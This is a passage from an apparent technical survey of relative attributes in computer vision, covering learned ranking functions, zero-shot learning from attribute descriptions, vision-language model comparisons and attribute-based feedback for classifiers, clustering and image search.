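The product is small only if both images have a good match. The minimum allows either image of the new pair to match the stronger image of the training pair, since it isn't yet known which new image is stronger. The distance d between two images is also learned separately for each attribute. For "smiling", it depended mainly on the mouth. A general similarity measure tended to pick other photographs of the same person, whatever their expression.

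On the difficult pairs, local learning raised accuracy for "open" from 60.2 to 74.9 per cent. The gains were smaller for "pointy" (59.6 to 63.7) and "sporty" (62.7 to 64.5), and accuracy for "comfortable" fell slightly, from 64.0 to 62.5. Yu and Grauman attribute the pattern to where the differences appear on the shoe. Openness depends on the top of the shoe and pointiness on the toe, but a shoe can look comfortable for many reasons. The method took about three seconds per comparison when it had 20,000 labelled pairs to search. Its scores aren't comparable across pairs, so ranking a whole collection would need a further step.

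Yu and Grauman found that training on similar pairs made no difference to accuracy on any of their datasets, so they simplified the original formulation by leaving out the γ terms. The dataset later grew, and its page at UT Austin describes a list of ten attributes, including "casual", "durable" and "sleek", with 4,000 ordered pairs for each.

### Differences too small to notice

A ranking function almost never gives two different images exactly the same score, so it almost always ranks one as more open or more serious, even if people can't see a difference. Yu and Grauman (2015), in *Just Noticeable Differences in Visual Attributes*, tried to predict when people would see a difference. Psychologists use the term *just noticeable difference* for the smallest change in something, such as the colour of a light, that people detect at least half the time.

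Yu and Grauman argue that two images should not be called equal just because their scores differ by less than a fixed amount, since the smallest visible difference varies between images. People notice small changes in some colours more easily than in others. Likewise, a given difference in "smiling" scores may be visible between two faces but not between two others.

Their method combines two pieces of evidence with Bayes' rule. It first compares the gap between the two scores with the gaps in training pairs that people could tell apart and in pairs they could not. It then finds the training pairs most similar to the new one, using the learned distance from their earlier work, and counts how many of them people could tell apart. It outputs the more probable answer, "different" or "equal".

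Yu and Grauman measured success with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a method's detections that are correct and R is the share of true cases that it detects. For ten face attributes, their method scored 74.0 and a fixed threshold scored 63.5. For the four shoe attributes, the scores were 63.8 and 60.1, though the fixed threshold did better for "comfortable". The true answers are uncertain. For shoes, "equal" meant that workers had not confidently agreed after seeing the pair twice, and for faces it included pairs with tied votes for "more" and "less". Some of these pairs may contain a difference that people see but interpret in opposite ways.

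### Learning the features as well

All of these methods learned weights for features that researchers had designed by hand. Souri, Noury and Adeli (2015), in *Deep Relative Attributes*, trained a neural network to learn the features and the ranking together. They started with a network that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs, and replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single score r. The difference between two scores becomes a probability that image i shows the attribute more strongly than image j:

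p = 1/(1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The training target t is 1 if people put image i first, 0 if they put image j first, and 0.5 if they judged the images equal. Training adjusts all the network's weights to reduce the loss −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p). Like slack, the loss for a wrongly ordered pair increases with the gap between its scores. For a correctly ordered pair, the loss shrinks as the gap widens but, unlike slack, never reaches zero.

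Singh and Lee (2016), in *End-to-End Localization and Ranking for Relative Attributes*, added a part to the network that finds the relevant region of the image. It outputs three numbers, which set the size and the horizontal and vertical position of a crop. A second part scores the image from both the crop and the whole picture. Nobody marks the relevant region in the training images. The network learns where to crop because a good crop makes it easier to order the two images in each training pair correctly.

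The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly, averaged over attributes. The first three columns of results come from Souri and colleagues. The second of these gives results for a linear ranking function on features from a network that they did not train further for the task.

| Dataset | Linear, hand-designed features | Linear, network features | Souri and colleagues | Singh and Lee |
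|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor scenes | 88.8 | 94.9 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Public figures | 80.6 | 84.3 | 94.5 | – |
| Faces, compared individually | 63.4 | 68.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| Shoes, easier pairs | 89.6 | 90.8 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Shoes, difficult pairs | 61.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 | – |

Most of the improvement on scenes came from better features, even with the old linear method, while the improvement on faces came mainly from training the features for the attribute. But the public figures were still ordered by person, with each person's rank copied to all their photographs, and Souri and colleagues note that this sometimes makes the labels inconsistent. A powerful network can learn to recognise eight people, so the 94.5 per cent result may partly measure that ability. The individually compared faces, on which the same method reached 82.2 per cent, are a better test of whether a system can judge a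 smile.

Singh and Lee's crops also give some evidence about what the scores depend on. The network selected the mouth for "smile" and the top of the head for "dark hair". Using only the crop instead of the whole picture raised accuracy from 82.7 to 93.2 per cent for "eyes open", but lowered it from 77.2 to 73.8 per cent for "young", which depends on the whole face. For "comfortable" shoes, the network selected the heel, which is a plausible cue but not everything a person would consider.

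Singh and Lee found that the models trained on tidy catalogue pictures of Zappos shoes were less accurate on a collection with more varied styles and poses. Accuracy fell from 94.9 to 82.5 per cent for "pointy" and from 97.5 to 93.6 per cent for "sporty".

### Which differences people mention

Two shoes may differ in dozens of attributes, but a person who compares them will mention only a few. Chen and Grauman, in *Compare and Contrast* (2018), studied these *prominent differences*. They showed each pair of images to seven annotators and asked which of ten attributes differed most noticeably. They collected answers for 4,990 pairs of shoes and 1,463 pairs of faces.

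At least three of the seven annotators chose the same attribute for 77 per cent of the shoe pairs and 87 per cent of the face pairs. Three out of seven is less than a majority, though Chen and Grauman call this a high level of agreement. Together, the seven annotators chose an average of 3.8 different attributes for a pair of shoes and 3.3 for a pair of faces. Many pairs evidently have several differences that someone might reasonably mention first.

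A simple way to predict the prominent attribute is to put the scores for all attributes on a common scale and choose the one with the widest gap. But a small difference may stand out if the images are otherwise alike, or if the attribute is unusual. Chen and Grauman therefore gave their model two numbers for each attribute, the average of the two images' scores and the size of the gap. With ten attributes, this makes 20 numbers per pair. A separate classifier for each attribute then uses all 20 to estimate how likely that attribute is to be prominent. This model was about 20 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the best of the simpler methods on shoes, and 6 to 15 points more accurate on faces.

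They also asked people to choose between two short descriptions of each image pair. One listed the three differences that the model ranked as most prominent, and the other listed three true differences chosen at random. Most judges preferred the model's description for 69 per cent of the shoe pairs and 61 per cent of the face pairs. Descriptions based on the annotators' answers, which the model was trained to predict, were preferred for the same share of shoe pairs and 70 per cent of face pairs.

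### Comparisons by vision-language models

Modern image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into feature vectors, still contain something like Parikh and Grauman's w·x. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) examined a range of these encoders and found directions in their feature space along which images are ordered by the strength of an attribute. A vision-language model can also be used to compare two images directly, without training a ranking function for the attribute.

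*VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) tested such models on pairs of very similar images. The attribute questions included which object had the larger defect and which of two chest X-rays showed whiter lungs. The emotion questions were about which face showed an emotion more strongly, which is close to the original question about the half-smile. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

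| | Attribute | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.9 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.9 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5-main | 72.9 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 83.6 | 93.1 |
| People | 92.0 | 93.0 |

The best model matched people at comparing emotions but scored 8.4 percentage points below them on attributes. Models that reason before they answer did better, and asking GPT-5-main to write out its reasoning raised its attribute score from 72.9 to 76.5 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

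Kim and colleagues also measured how large a difference had to be before GPT-4o could detect it. They drew simple coloured shapes and changed the brightness of one. The model's accuracy exceeded 70 per cent only when the brightness changed by about 25 per cent of the full range, and it was close to chance when the change was 5 per cent. Training may partly explain this. Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Same or Not?* that the usual training data reward broad distinctions, such as cat or dog, over fine detail. They trained models on 561,000 questions about whether two similar pictures showed the same object, and the models became better at fine distinctions, even for kinds of images not in the training set.

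## Teaching a new category by describing it

In zero-shot learning, a person introduces a new category, such as the zebra, by listing its attributes instead of supplying pictures. Researchers call a category *seen* if the system has training images of it and *unseen* if the system has only a description.

Lampert and colleagues described each kind of animal as a whole so that descriptions would take little effort and require only common knowledge.

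### Direct Attribute Prediction

Their main method, *Direct Attribute Prediction* (DAP), has two stages. In the first, a separate classifier for each attribute, trained on the seen categories, estimates the probability that a new image has that attribute. In the second, the system compares these probabilities with the description of each unseen category and chooses the category c with the highest value of

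∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ).

Here x is the image's feature vector, and aₘᶜ is the value, yes or no, of attribute m in the description of category c. The numerator is the classifier's probability that the image has this value. The denominator is the share of seen categories that have it, so a match on a rare attribute counts for more than a match on a common one. The symbol ∏ means multiplying the ratios for all the attributes.

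Suppose the unseen categories are zebra, tiger and horse, and the vocabulary has only three attributes. For one photograph, the classifiers give a probability of 0.8 for "striped", 0.6 for "hooved" and 0.1 for "orange". Among the seen animals, 20 per cent are striped, 50 per cent are hooved and 20 per cent are orange.

| | Striped | Hooved | Orange | Product of probabilities | After dividing by the shares |
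|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | yes | no | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432 | 5.4 |
| Tiger | yes | no | yes | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.032 | 1.6 |
| Horse | no | yes | no | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.108 | 0.34 |

The system answers "zebra". The division moves the tiger ahead of the horse because stripes are rare among the seen animals and the photograph probably shows them.

In the original experiment, the system learned 85 attributes from 40 of the animals in Animals with Attributes and had to recognise the other ten from their descriptions. DAP was right 40.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. An ordinary classifier trained on pictures reached 65.9 per cent. Lampert and colleagues also tried an indirect method, which reached 27.8 per cent. It first estimates how likely an image is to show each of the 40 training animals, then works out the attributes from those animals'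 descriptions.

### Describing a category by comparison

DAP cannot separate categories that have the same yes-or-no description, such as tall buildings, inside-city scenes and streets in Parikh and Grauman's data.

Comparing a new category with seen ones allows many more descriptions than yes-or-no attributes do. Six yes-or-no attributes have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. If six seen categories all differ in the strength of an attribute, a new category can fall below them all, in one of the five gaps between them, or above them all, which makes seven possible positions. With six attributes, this gives 7⁶ = 117,649 combinations, although ties between categories reduce the number.

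Parikh and Grauman used this idea for a relative form of zero-shot learning. Their ranking functions, trained on ordered pairs, give each image one score per attribute, so with M attributes each image is a point in M-dimensional space. The images of a seen category form a cloud of points, which the system summarises as a *Gaussian*, a bell-shaped distribution. Its mean is the centre, and its covariance matrix describes how widely the scores spread and how they vary together.

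An unseen category has no images and therefore no cloud, so the system uses the description to place its centre. Suppose the mean furriness score is 0.2 for giraffes, 1.0 for bears and 1.8 for rabbits. The average gap between neighbours is 0.8. The system then applies one of four rules:

- For "furrier than giraffes but less furry than bears", it puts the mean halfway between the two, at 0.6.
- For "less furry than giraffes", it goes one average gap below the giraffes, to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.
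- For "furrier than rabbits", it goes one average gap above the rabbits, to 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. (The formula printed in the paper has the wrong index here. The mean should be that of the category named in the description.)
- If the description doesn't mention furriness, it uses the mean and variance of all the training images.

For the first three rules, the new category's spread is the average of the seen categories' covariance matrices. The system then assigns each new image to the category, seen or unseen, under which the image's scores are most probable.

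If furriness were the only attribute and all the categories had the same spread, the animal placed at 0.6 would receive every image with a score between 0.4 and 0.8. But "between giraffes and bears" doesn't specify how close the animal is to either, and if its real mean were 0.9, most of its pictures would be classified as bears. Parikh and Grauman suggest that the method could also use stronger statements, such as "significantly more furry", and that images of the new category could correct its position later.

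### The 2011 experiments

Parikh and Grauman tested the method on their outdoor scene and public figure datasets, each with eight categories. In the basic test, six categories were seen and two were unseen, with 30 training images per category. They trained each attribute's ranking function on comparisons between four pairs of seen categories. They described each unseen category by comparing it with the nearest seen category on each side, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

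They compared the method with DAP and with a version that kept the Gaussians and the placement rules but replaced the ranking scores with scores from yes-or-no classifiers. The second comparison shows how much of any advantage comes from the ranking functions.

The relative method was the most accurate of the three even when all eight categories were seen. All three became less accurate as more categories lost their training images. The relative method kept its lead until only three seen categories remained, when it did about as well as the classifier-score version. With two seen categories, a comparison contains no more information than a yes-or-no label, but the relative method and the classifier-score version both still did better than DAP.

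The relative method gave good results with only two labelled pairs per attribute, out of the 15 pairs that six seen categories form. With one pair, it still did well on scenes but fell behind the classifier-score version on faces. The other methods had an advantage in this test because they used yes-or-no labels for all six seen categories.

Parikh and Grauman also shortened the descriptions of the unseen categories. Accuracy fell for every method, but much more steeply for DAP than for the two that used comparisons. A single comparison can place a category between two others, while a yes-or-no value only puts it in one of two groups.

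Finally, they made the comparisons looser by choosing seen categories up to three places away in the ordering. For example, a person might compare Miley Cyrus's age with that of someone much older instead of Scarlett Johansson's. Accuracy changed little, which matters because someone describing a new category shouldn't have to search the whole list for its closest neighbours.

These descriptions were probably better than a user's would be. They came from the same colleague's ordering as the training comparisons, so they could not contradict what the system had learned. The experiments tested the effect of using fewer and looser comparisons, but did not test the effect of wrong ones.

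### Why descriptions fail

DAP multiplies probabilities, so one confident mistake can outweigh several correct answers. If tall grass hides the hooves in the zebra photograph, the probability for "hooved" might drop from 0.6 to 0.1. The zebra's score would then fall from 5.4 to 0.9 and the tiger's would rise from 1.6 to 3.6, so the system would answer "tiger" even though it detected the stripes correctly.

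A longer list of attributes helps only if the errors are fairly independent. In *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, Akata, Perronnin and colleagues object that DAP assumes attributes are independent, which is generally false. If blue backgrounds raise the scores for "swims", "ocean" and "flippers" together, DAP counts the same misleading evidence three times. Akata and colleagues also point out that DAP trains its attribute classifiers separately from the final task, so they may be good at predicting attributes but poor at separating categories.

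An alternative method still uses attribute descriptions but trains the system to choose the category directly. It scores an image x against a category y as θ(x)ᵀWφ(y), where θ(x) is the image's feature vector, φ(y) is the list of the category's attribute values, and W is a table of learned weights. Training adjusts W so that the correct category scores higher than the others. A person can still add a category by writing a new φ(y), but the system no longer has to judge each attribute separately and accurately.

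Detectors may also fail on new categories. In *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014), Jayaraman and Grauman give two reasons. Attributes often occur together, so a system trained on furry brown bears has little chance to learn "furry" and "brown" separately. One word can also describe very different appearances, as with a bumpy road and a bumpy rash.

Some early results made this transfer look easier than it was. In *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), Xian, Lampert and colleagues reran DAP with features from a neural network and reached 57.1 per cent accuracy on the original test animals. But the network had already learned to classify six of the ten "unseen" animals, including the giant panda and the leopard, from labelled pictures. When Xian and colleagues chose test animals the network had not trained on, accuracy fell to 44.1 per cent.

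The usual test was also easier than most real uses, because the system only had to choose among the unseen categories, while in practice a picture may also show an animal seen in training. When Xian and colleagues allowed seen animals as answers too, DAP recognised 88.7 per cent of the pictures of seen animals and 0.0 per cent of the pictures of unseen ones. Because the attribute classifiers had learned from the seen animals, the descriptions of those animals fitted almost any picture better than the descriptions of unseen ones did.

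### Allowing for unreliable detectors

Jayaraman and Grauman kept the attribute descriptions, but their method measures how often each detector is wrong and accounts for those errors when it learns a new category.

One method uses *random forests*, which combine many decision trees. Each branch of a tree tests one attribute, such as whether the score for "grey" is above a threshold, and sends the example left or right. Since the unseen categories have no images, the method trains the trees on descriptions. In a simple version, a description of elephants as grey always goes left at the test for "grey". This assumes that every elephant picture will pass the test, which real detectors can't guarantee.

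The improved version tests the detector on separate images labelled with attributes. If the detector's score for "grey" passes the threshold in only 60 per cent of the grey images, the tree sends 0.6 of the elephant down the left branch and 0.4 down the right. One description can therefore stand in for a set of pictures, including the errors the detector would be likely to make on them.

The tree selects tests by *information gain*, the amount by which a test reduces uncertainty about the category. With one elephant and one polar bear, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A perfect "grey" detector separates them and gains the full bit. If the detector responds to 60 per cent of grey images and 20 per cent of others, the left branch holds 0.6 of an elephant and 0.2 of a polar bear, and the right branch holds 0.4 and 0.8. The gain is only about 0.12 bits. A detector that responds equally often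 to both kinds of image gains nothing, so the tree will use a more reliable attribute if there is one.

The table shows the percentage of images from unseen categories that each method recognised. The object images come from Farhadi and colleagues' collection, and the scene images come from the SUN dataset, with ten unseen types of scene.

| Method | Animals | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
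| DAP | 40.5 | 18.1 | 52.5 |
| Random forest, ignoring detector errors | 36.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| Jayaraman and Grauman's full method | 43.0 | 26.0 | 56.2 |
| Full method, with the true error rates for the unseen categories | 54.2 | 33.5 | 66.7 |

The gain over DAP was small for animals but grew to about eight points when the detectors had only 500 training images and were presumably less reliable. The last row is an upper bound because its error rates were measured on the test images. It shows that detectors make different errors on new categories and knowing those errors in advance would raise accuracy by another 7 to 11 points.

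The full method also allows for pictures that don't match their category's description. For example, people have hands, but a photograph may not show them. Jayaraman and Grauman changed some "yes" values to "no" in extra copies of each description. This improved results for animals and objects but not for scenes.

Replacing the named attributes with automatically discovered ones raised accuracy on the animals from 43.0 to 48.7 per cent. But a person can't easily describe a new animal with attributes that have no names. Another experiment combined a description with labelled images, and the description still helped when 200 images were available.

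Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, addressed the same weakness by predicting from an image whether a system was likely to fail on it. Predicting when attribute detectors were likely to fail improved zero-shot learning on four datasets.

### Teaching from text in 2025 and 2026

Methods that use attribute descriptions have improved greatly. The table compares the method from *Multi-Granularity Mutual Refinement Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) with DAP and Akata and colleagues' method, using Xian and colleagues' test results for the latter two. Each cell gives the percentage of images from unseen categories that were recognised, first with only unseen categories as possible answers, then with seen categories added. Animals with Attributes 2 has new pictures of the same 50 animals as the original.

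| Method | Animals with Attributes 2 | CUB birds | SUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 46.1 / 0.0 | 40.0 / 1.7 | 39.9 / 4.2 |
| Akata and colleagues | 62.5 / 14.0 | 54.9 / 23.7 | 58.1 / 21.8 |
| *Multi-Granularity Mutual Refinement Network* | 71.5 / 64.6 | 81.5 / 74.2 | 65.6 / 52.0 |

The second figure in each cell has changed most. Competition from seen categories no longer prevents these systems from recognising unseen ones.

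Most current systems don't need a list of attributes. Vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP turn both images and text into vectors, and learn to give matching pairs similar vectors. To add a category, a person writes a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra". The model then chooses the category whose phrase vector is closest in direction to the image vector. The phrase can also be a longer description, including one written by a language model.

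In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested this on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 categories. They put each category's name into seven short phrases, such as "a bad photo of the zebra", and averaged the phrases' vectors. With this method, the original CLIP from 2021 was right 77.0 per cent of the time and SigLIP 2, from 2025, 85.0 per cent. EVA-02, a model trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, reached 90.1 per cent. Using text is therefore still less accurate than training on labelled images, but the gap here is about 5 points, compared with about 25 in Lampert and colleagues' experiment.

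Volkov and colleagues also used SigLIP 2's image vectors to classify images by finding the most similar labelled pictures. Accuracy was 46.6 per cent with one labelled picture per category, 84.3 per cent with 250 and 85.4 per cent with 500. By this measure, the seven phrases were about as effective as several hundred labelled pictures per category. Replacing ImageNet's category names with clearer ones also raised SigLIP 2's accuracy from 81.1 to 83.5 per cent when the model received only the name.

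A name works this well largely because the model has already learned from pictures paired with text about the same thing. The category is new to the task but usually not to the model, so this isn't zero-shot learning in Lampert and colleagues' sense. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), researchers connected a vision network trained only on images to a language model, and left certain concepts out of the paired training. Each half could already recognise the concepts, but the combined models failed to detect them in pictures. So a model can learn facts about zebras from text, and learn to tell zebras from other animals in images, without connecting the two.

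Vision-language models still have difficulty with unusual concepts. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 models on 560 phrases, including fictional things, culturally specific objects and unusual viewpoints. They counted a concept as recognised if the match between the image and its phrase scored above a threshold, set for each model so that at most about 5 per cent of ordinary pictures should exceed it for any of the phrases. The best scores were 79.8 per cent on the full set and 59.6 per cent on a harder subset. On the full set, models released in 2025 averaged 72.5 per cent, slightly less than the 2024 models, which averaged 74.6 per cent.

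Fine distinctions are also hard to teach through text. *CAST* (2026) presents a way to add new categories to an existing image classifier from text, without more training images. Most combinations of classifier and text model recognised 60 to 80 per cent of pictures of unseen animals, but only 22 to 36 per cent of pictures of CUB's bird species. The paper's explanation is that new animals share broad attributes with familiar ones, while many of the details that separate bird species don't appear in the categories already learned.

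When a model doesn't know a name, a person can also show it an example. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, created pictures of 90 new visual concepts and compared five models with 2,400 human judgements. The models had trouble learning concepts from examples that contradicted what they had learned before. They also applied the new names too broadly, including to altered objects that people said the names didn't fit.

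An example alone can be ambiguous, because a picture of a small red cup might stand for "cup", "red" or "small". *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tests whether models can learn a concept from one positive example and a few negative ones, which rule out some of the possible meanings. Even leading models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, did substantially better when told which kinds of attribute to consider.

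## Correcting a classifier and steering an image search with attributes

In zero-shot learning, a person describes a category before the system has made any mistakes. It can be easier to wait until the system mislabels a picture and then explain why the label is wrong. *Attribute feedback* is a correction or search request phrased in attributes, such as "too open to be a forest".

### Explaining a wrong label

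In ordinary active learning, each label a person gives applies to only one image. Parkash and Parikh (2012), in *Attributes for Classifier Feedback*, let the person add a reason, which the system can apply to other images. They assume a pool of unlabelled images and a set of attributes whose ranking functions the system has already learned. After a random first image, each round has five steps.

1. A separate classifier for each category estimates the probability that an image belongs to it. The system scales these probabilities to add up to 1 and selects the image with the highest *entropy*, −Σp log p, which measures how undecided the classifiers are. With three categories, the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.56 bits, while 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have only 0.57.
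2. The system shows the image to the teacher with its most probable label, such as "forest".
3. The teacher accepts or rejects the label. After a rejection, the teacher picks one attribute and says that the image has too much of it, or not enough, to be a forest.
4. The system looks up the image's score for that attribute. After "too open to be a forest", every unlabelled image that scores at least as high becomes a negative example for "forest". After "not open enough", every image that scores the same or lower does.
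5. The system retrains its classifiers.

Suppose the selected image scores 1.2 for "open", and four other images in the pool score 0.3, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0. If the teacher says the selected image is "too open to be a forest", the images at 1.4 and 2.0 become negative examples. The selected image is a third, because the teacher rejected its label. The answer doesn't determine whether the images at 0.3 and 1.1 are forests.

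The image at 1.4 might show a forest clearing, which is more open than the selected image but still a forest, or dense forest that the ranking function scored too high. In either case, the inferred label is wrong. Parkash and Parikh limit the damage by letting the teacher's direct labels override inferred ones. If the system later selects the clearing and the teacher labels it "forest", that label replaces the inferred one, and no later explanation can change it. Some wrong labels will remain, because the method is meant to spare the teacher from checking the whole pool. Parkash and Parikh expect the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones, partly because support vector machines tolerate some wrong labels.

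The teacher explains only rejections because one reason is enough to rule out a category. Explaining why a picture shows a coast could take several attributes, such as being open and natural and having a visible horizon and a body of water.

The attributes affect only the training labels, so the final classifier can use any image features, including ones without names. Unlike in models that predict through named attributes, changing an attribute score for a new image would not change its label.

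### When an explanation helps most

An explanation should help most when the teacher's other feedback is least informative. With eight scene categories, a teacher who corrects "forest" to "coast" gives all eight classifiers a training example, positive for "coast" and negative for the other seven. The explanation adds more negative examples, but only for "forest". A teacher who can only reject "forest" gives just that classifier a single negative example, so the explanation may supply most of what the system learns from that answer.

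When there are many categories, a person teaching a classifier often doesn't know the correct label but can see why the classifier's label is wrong. Biswas and Parikh (2013), in *Simultaneous Active Learning of Classifiers & Attributes via Relative Feedback*, give the example of a surveillance system that labels a teenager with the name of an elderly person. A supervisor may not know who the teenager is, but can see that they are too young to be that person.

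Parkash and Parikh tested four tasks, using the outdoor scenes for all of them and the public figures for all except tagging.

| Task | What a rejection tells the system without an explanation | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a few categories | The correct category | Little improvement |
| Choosing among many categories | Only that the guess is wrong | Improvement, larger with ordinary image features than with attribute scores |
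| Tagging images that can fit several categories | Only that one tag is wrong | Large improvement |
| Separating one category from everything else | The correct answer, since there are only two | More improvement than with a few categories |

The "many categories" task had only eight categories, but the teacher could not supply the correct one. Results are averages over 20 trials, each with a pool of 50 images. Parkash and Parikh report that in many cases their method matched the accuracy of label-only teaching with a fifth of the user's time. However, their graphs show the number of responses, not time, and choosing a reason takes longer than saying yes or no.

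Mechanical Turk workers gave the explanations beforehand rather than teaching the system live. They looked at 240 scene images and, for each possible wrong category, chose the truest of twelve statements. If all five workers chose different statements, as happened in 18 per cent of cases, the system received no explanation. For faces, workers compared people instead of photographs, so every picture of Miley Cyrus mistaken for Scarlett Johansson received the same explanation. The category labels came from the datasets, except for the tags, which workers supplied.

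A simulated teacher who always chose the most useful explanation did better than the workers. Parkash and Parikh attribute the gap mainly to the workers' lack of motivation, but even a motivated teacher would find it hard to choose the best explanation. If the image is far more open than any forest, "too open" is a safe explanation but may apply to few other images. If the image is only slightly too open, the same explanation applies to more images but mislabels more of them.

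### Learning the attributes during teaching

Biswas and Parikh addressed this problem by weighting the inferred examples. An image far beyond the selected one in the ordering counts more than one just past it, so in the example above, the image at 2.0 would count more than the possible clearing at 1.4. An image also gains weight when several explanations rule it out.

Biswas and Parikh also removed the need to train the attributes in advance. If a teacher says a picture is "too open to be a forest", it must be more open than every picture the teacher has labelled "forest". The system can pair the new picture with each of those and use the ordered pairs to train a ranking function for "open". A teacher can therefore introduce a new attribute at any time. But when workers described differences in their own words, Biswas and Parikh had to group answers such as "young", "old" and "age" by hand.

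Attributes learned during teaching ordered images less accurately than those trained in advance, but they produced better category classifiers. Biswas and Parikh traced this to the negative examples. After 300 rounds with 60 public figures, the attributes trained in advance had added an average of 415 negative examples, of which about 1.3 per cent were wrong. Those learned during teaching had added 210, with about 0.6 per cent wrong. Because each person had few pictures in the pool, even these low error rates meant that the attributes trained in advance had put about 80 per cent of a person's own pictures among the negatives, compared with about 15 per cent for those learned during teaching.

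Selecting the most uncertain image also worked poorly when the teacher could only accept or reject a guess. Random selection did better until about round 125 on the set of eight public figures, probably because an uncertain guess is often wrong and a rejection reveals little about the right category. Biswas and Parikh's selection method estimates how much uncertainty each possible answer would remove, taking into account the labels that an explanation would spread to other images. It beat random selection and the usual entropy rule on all three of their datasets.

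The table compares their full method with training on a completely labelled pool. The accuracies in the third column are calculated from the shares that Biswas and Parikh report.

| Dataset | Rounds of feedback | Accuracy with feedback | Accuracy with every image labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight public figures | 150 | about 53% | 84% |
| Sixty public figures | 300 | about 28% | 48% |
| Ten types of shoe | 150 | about 44% | 68% |

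Fully labelling an image rules out every category but one. By that measure, the teacher's responses supplied on average only 13 per cent of the information in a complete set of labels. Workers had again provided the feedback beforehand, and it depended only on the true and predicted categories, so it could not reflect anything particular to one photograph.

### Explaining how to group images

*Clustering* software sorts images by similarity into groups that have no labels yet, but people may want different groupings of the same images. One person might sort faces by age and another by whether they have glasses. A common solution is to ask a person whether two images belong together. Each answer creates a *must-link* or *cannot-link* constraint, but clustering usually needs a great many of these.

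Lad and Parikh, in *Interactively Guiding Semi-Supervised Clustering via Attribute-based Explanations* (2014), also asked users why two images belong together or apart. If a user says two shoes belong together because both are red and have high heels, the system links all the shoes it detects as red and high-heeled. With 100 such shoes, one answer produces 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairwise constraints. If a user says two people belong apart because the first is much older, the system separates everyone who looks older than the first from everyone who looks younger than the second.

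On average, 86 per cent of the inferred cannot-link constraints were correct, but only 60 per cent of the must-link constraints were, perhaps because two images can share the named attributes and still differ in some other way that matters. Giving less weight to constraints based on uncertain attribute scores usually improved the results. Because the vocabulary was limited, answers 20 to 100 added only 13 per cent as many new constraints as the first 20 answers.

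Even so, the explanations helped on collections of scenes, shoes and faces. Lad and Parikh measured success with Jaccard's coefficient, which is the share of image pairs put together by both the system and the correct grouping, out of all pairs put together by either. The coefficient rose by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 100 answers. Without explanations, the same gain would have taken about 20 times as many constraints. For many rounds, adding the same number of constraints between random pairs gave worse results than using no constraints, so the benefit did not come from the number of constraints alone.

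Lad and Parikh also timed the workers. An answer with an explanation took about 17 seconds, and one without took about 5. On 1,000 pictures of shoes, their method reached a coefficient of 70 per cent in 40 per cent of the time taken by questions about random pairs. The saving in time was much smaller than the saving in the number of answers.

### Like these, but sportier

Someone shopping for shoes may have a clear picture in mind but no keywords that describe it exactly. Search systems before 2012 commonly used *relevance feedback*, in which users marked results as relevant or irrelevant. The system then had to infer what the user liked or disliked about each one. *WhittleSearch* (Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman, 2012) lets users say directly what should be different, as in "like these, but sportier".

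The system turns each statement into a constraint on an attribute score, then ranks all the images by how many constraints they satisfy. Suppose a user wants something sportier and less shiny than shoe A, with a higher heel than shoe B. An image satisfies all three constraints if it scores above A's 0.5 for "sporty", below A's 1.0 for "shiny", and above B's 0.2 for "high at the heel".

| Candidate | Sporty (above 0.5) | Shiny (below 1.0) | High at the heel (above 0.2) | Constraints satisfied |
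|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe P | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Shoe Q | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Shoe R | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |

Shoe P comes first, but Q and R stay in the list, so one bad attribute score doesn't remove an image. The user can comment on the new results in the next round. The user can also ask for a heel higher than one shoe's and lower than another's, a range that a keyword such as "high-heeled" cannot express.

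Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman (2015), in an extended version of *WhittleSearch*, tested the method on 14,658 pictures of shoes with ten attributes, and on pictures of public figures and outdoor scenes. They gave each user a target image so they could check how close the results came to it. Their main measure compares the top 50 results with a ranking of all the images by similarity to the target, based on people's judgements. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to higher-ranked results.

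The table shows this score for simulated users on 100 searches. The first figure in each cell is for attribute feedback and the second for relevance feedback.

| Images available for comment | Shoes | Faces | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the target | 0.39 / 0.12 | 0.60 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.18 |
| Unlike the target | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.41 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.18 |
| Half of each | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.32 |

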